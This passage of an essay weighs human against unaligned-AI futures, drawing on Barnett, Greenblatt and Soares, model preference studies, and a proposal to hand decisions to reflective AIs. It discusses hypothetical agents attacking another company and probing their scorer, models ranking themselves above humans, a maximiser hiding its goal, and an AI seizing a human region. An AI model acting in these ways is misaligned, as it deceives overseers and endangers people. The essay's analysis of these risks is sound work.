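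By the end, the positions were closer than they first seemed. Barnett agreed there were some weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs. Greenblatt said none of his points made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI was less valuable. He guessed that leaving the future to other humans would reduce its value, by his own standards, by a factor of 5 to 20, and leaving it to unaligned AIs by a factor of 20 to 100. Comparing the two low figures and then the two high figures, the human future would be only four or five times as good as the AI one.

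### How far the argument reaches simple goals

The factor of four or five may seem small because Greenblatt and Barnett were mostly discussing AIs other than paperclip maximisers. Barnett doesn't expect anyone to create a real paperclip maximiser. He thinks even unaligned language models will probably have concepts and preferences fairly close to human ones, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. He compares them to employees, who don't share all their employer's goals but are still polite and useful and fit into the wider culture. Shah said he might agree if this was what Barnett meant by "unaligned", since it sounded as though people had been "pretty successful with alignment".

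Another commenter thought the whole disagreement came from two different pictures of advanced AI. People who follow Yudkowsky tend to imagine a pure optimiser whose capability doesn't depend on curiosity, joy or friendship, and they wouldn't call the future it creates a civilisation. Barnett imagines a large population of varied and probably conscious minds that make things and enjoy using them.

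Only one of the two parts of his argument therefore applies to an optimiser with a simple goal. If humans would do little good with the universe, the human future is less valuable whatever the alternative is. But the claim that unaligned AIs might care about good experiences assumes that they have learned something like human values, which a paperclip maximiser has not.

### What existing systems seem to want

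Studies of existing models might help show which picture is more accurate. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then tested whether a single scale of value could account for all the answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers than smaller ones, and some of the resulting rankings were disturbing, including some that placed the model itself above some humans.

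Such a scale can't show which outcomes are goals in themselves for a model. A model may rank an outcome highly because it leads to something else, or because that answer suits the character it has learned to play. The researchers also chose the outcomes, so the questions couldn't reveal a strange goal that nobody thought to ask about. And a model that ranks outcomes consistently in conversation may not act to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

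The answers may also depend on how the researcher asks. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested language models for cultural preferences in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and found that the results varied greatly with question format. In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog still considered current AIs too inconsistent over time to trust with major decisions. Such inconsistency fits badly with the idea that today's models already maximise one simple goal. But it is also little evidence that a model has human-like values, and a later system could be much more coherent.

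Evidence from what AI agents do would have a similar limitation. For example, hundreds of agents in a security test might break into another company's computers, and their messages might show them trying to understand the program that scored their results.

Agents with many different terminal goals could have joined this attack, because understanding the scorer would be useful to all of them. One agent might want a high score for its own sake. Another might want to complete the task and think that the scorer would reveal what the task required. A third might want to avoid being retrained, and a fourth might have learned in training that studying the scorer tends to work. The attack would show that agents can pursue a narrow aim together in ways that nobody authorised. But it would be almost no evidence of what they would do with a galaxy, even though they would seem at first to have the simple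 goal of getting high scores.

Even good evidence that an AI had human-like goals would not be entirely reassuring. Soares points out that minds which share some of our concerns are the most likely to produce both very good futures and very bad ones. An AI that learned from human writing to care about conscious experience might create wonderful lives, but it might also have learned cruelty or a desire for revenge. A paperclip maximiser has no interest in making lives good or bad, which is a reason to expect its future to have a value close to zero.

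### Soares's ranking of controllers

In 2022, Soares ranked four possible controllers of the future, with what he thinks is a large drop in value at each step. The best, in his view, would be humans who have learned to direct a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. Humans who never build a superintelligence come second, and a random alien species acting on its considered wishes comes third. The kind of misaligned superintelligence that he expects present methods to produce comes last.

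He and his colleague Rob Bensinger made the ranking more precise by sorting futures into several grades. A "strong utopia" achieves at least 95% of what is possible. A "weak utopia" achieves less, but is at least as good as filling all reachable space with glorious civilisations of more or less ordinary humans. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling that space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. The remaining grades cover futures that are at least as good as an empty universe, with or without much consciousness, and futures that are worse than an empty universe.

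Soares gave rough odds for humans who never build superintelligence. The table converts them to percentages, which are rounded:

| Outcome | If nobody else interferes | If aliens or their AIs may take over |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious, but no better than that | 7% | 15% |
| Little or no consciousness | 7% | 42% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |

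If nobody interferes, he gives humans about an 82% chance of some kind of utopia, even without superintelligence. This estimate is far more optimistic than the views of Barnett and Bentham's Bulldog, but it depends on people always being free to leave a failing society and start another elsewhere. Without this freedom, he sees a large chance that humanity will get stuck in a bad state. The second column is much worse because he gives humans only a 20% chance of keeping control. He gives aliens 50% and a misaligned AI built by aliens 30%.

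Soares ranks the AIs we are likely to build below aliens because of how they come about. Evolution selects creatures for leaving descendants over many generations, and the goals it produces, such as caring for children or cooperating with neighbours, are more likely to overlap with ours. AI developers reward systems for doing well at tasks chosen to make them capable. Soares expects this training to produce simpler and stranger goals, and describes the likely result as "a wasteland of molecular squiggles". He also gives about a 90% chance that, out of hundreds of superintelligent AIs produced independently, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

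He calls all these numbers rough and unstable. Misaligned AI's low ranking also depends on assumptions that Barnett rejects. If training on human writing gives AIs human-like values, as Barnett expects, they might rank above the aliens. If it teaches them about those values without making them want to act on them, Soares's ranking could still be right. The evidence from current systems doesn't settle which is happening.

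Soares and Barnett also mean different things by success. In Soares's top-ranked scenario, people have solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would *ideally* want. He gives this scenario a close to 100% chance of utopia, which is almost true by definition. Barnett's aligned AIs share the preferences people actually have, including selfish and short-sighted ones. Someone could therefore agree with both of them, expecting a wonderful future in Soares's scenario and a mediocre one in Barnett's. The future humans would probably make seems closer to Barnett's description, unless people make a serious effort to work out what they would want after more thought.

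### Giving the decisions to a better successor

Greenblatt noticed a practical consequence of Barnett's pessimism. If humans and ordinary unaligned AIs would both waste nearly everything, handing most resources to a carefully designed AI should bring enormous gains. People would have to be able to agree that the AI's moral views were reasonable without knowing their own place in the future.

Bentham's Bulldog defends a plan of this sort. Humans would gradually hand over the most important decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. If there are objective moral truths, the AIs should act on them. If there are none, they should look for a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. Before any of this, the AIs would have to meet six conditions:

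- strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other aims;
- real skill at philosophy and an interest in moral truth;
- no wish to make their present values permanent;
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
- enough intelligence for the decisions they would make;
- a record of good decisions when less was at stake.

A paperclip maximiser would fail at least the first three. If it is competent, it has strong reason to hide its goal until revealing it is safe, and it would never willingly let reflection change that goal.

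The essay proposes dividing up space to make the plan acceptable to people who dislike where such reflection might lead. Human values would govern the solar system, and perhaps somewhat more, while the AIs used distant regions to create as much value as possible. Most people care mainly about what happens near home, and nobody could reach the distant regions for a very long time. On a linear view, leaving people the solar system would sacrifice even less value than a hedonist would lose by sparing the Milky Way.

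On such a view, the gains could be so large that even a reckless handover would look worthwhile. Take the upper ends of the essay's guesses, 0.1 for a compromise world and 0.01 for an unguided one, and suppose that a failed handover produces a paperclip maximiser worth 0.0001. Handing over would then have a higher expected value than keeping control if it had more than about a 10% chance of success. But at that threshold, there would be about a 90% chance that the maximiser would kill everyone. It would be strange to accept that risk when people could wait and improve the odds first. Waiting a few centuries would use up very little of a future that may last for trillions of years. The essay also says that people shouldn't hand over control until they are sure they have solved alignment, unless the alternative is worse.

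The plan also leaves maximal value undefined. Total utilitarians think any extra life with more happiness than suffering makes the world better, while critical-level theorists think the life's welfare must be above some higher threshold. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the critical-level ideal might achieve only about 1% of what total utilitarians want, and that the total utilitarian ideal might be bad by critical-level theorists' standards if most of its lives fall below their threshold. If the best use of distant space turned out to be an immense number of lives barely worth living, many people would be horrified even though their own solar system was untouched.

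If the AIs became convinced of hedonism, they might fill the distant regions with hedonium. The result would look as uniform as a universe of paperclips, but it would come from long moral reflection, and the AIs could still change course if they found a mistake. People who think hedonism is false would regard nearly everything outside the human region as wasted. They might prefer to divide distant space again, giving one part to each of the main moral views. That is closer to the compromise the essay recommends if there are no moral truths to find.

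The border would be hard to guarantee. The essay says the AIs should be free to revise their values, but people near Earth would need them to keep the agreement for billions of years. An AI that came to think the human region was a terrible waste, or full of animals in pain, might decide it ought to take over. People could ask it to treat the agreement as permanent, but that would lock in at least one value, which they would have to choose before the AI had finished thinking about ethics.
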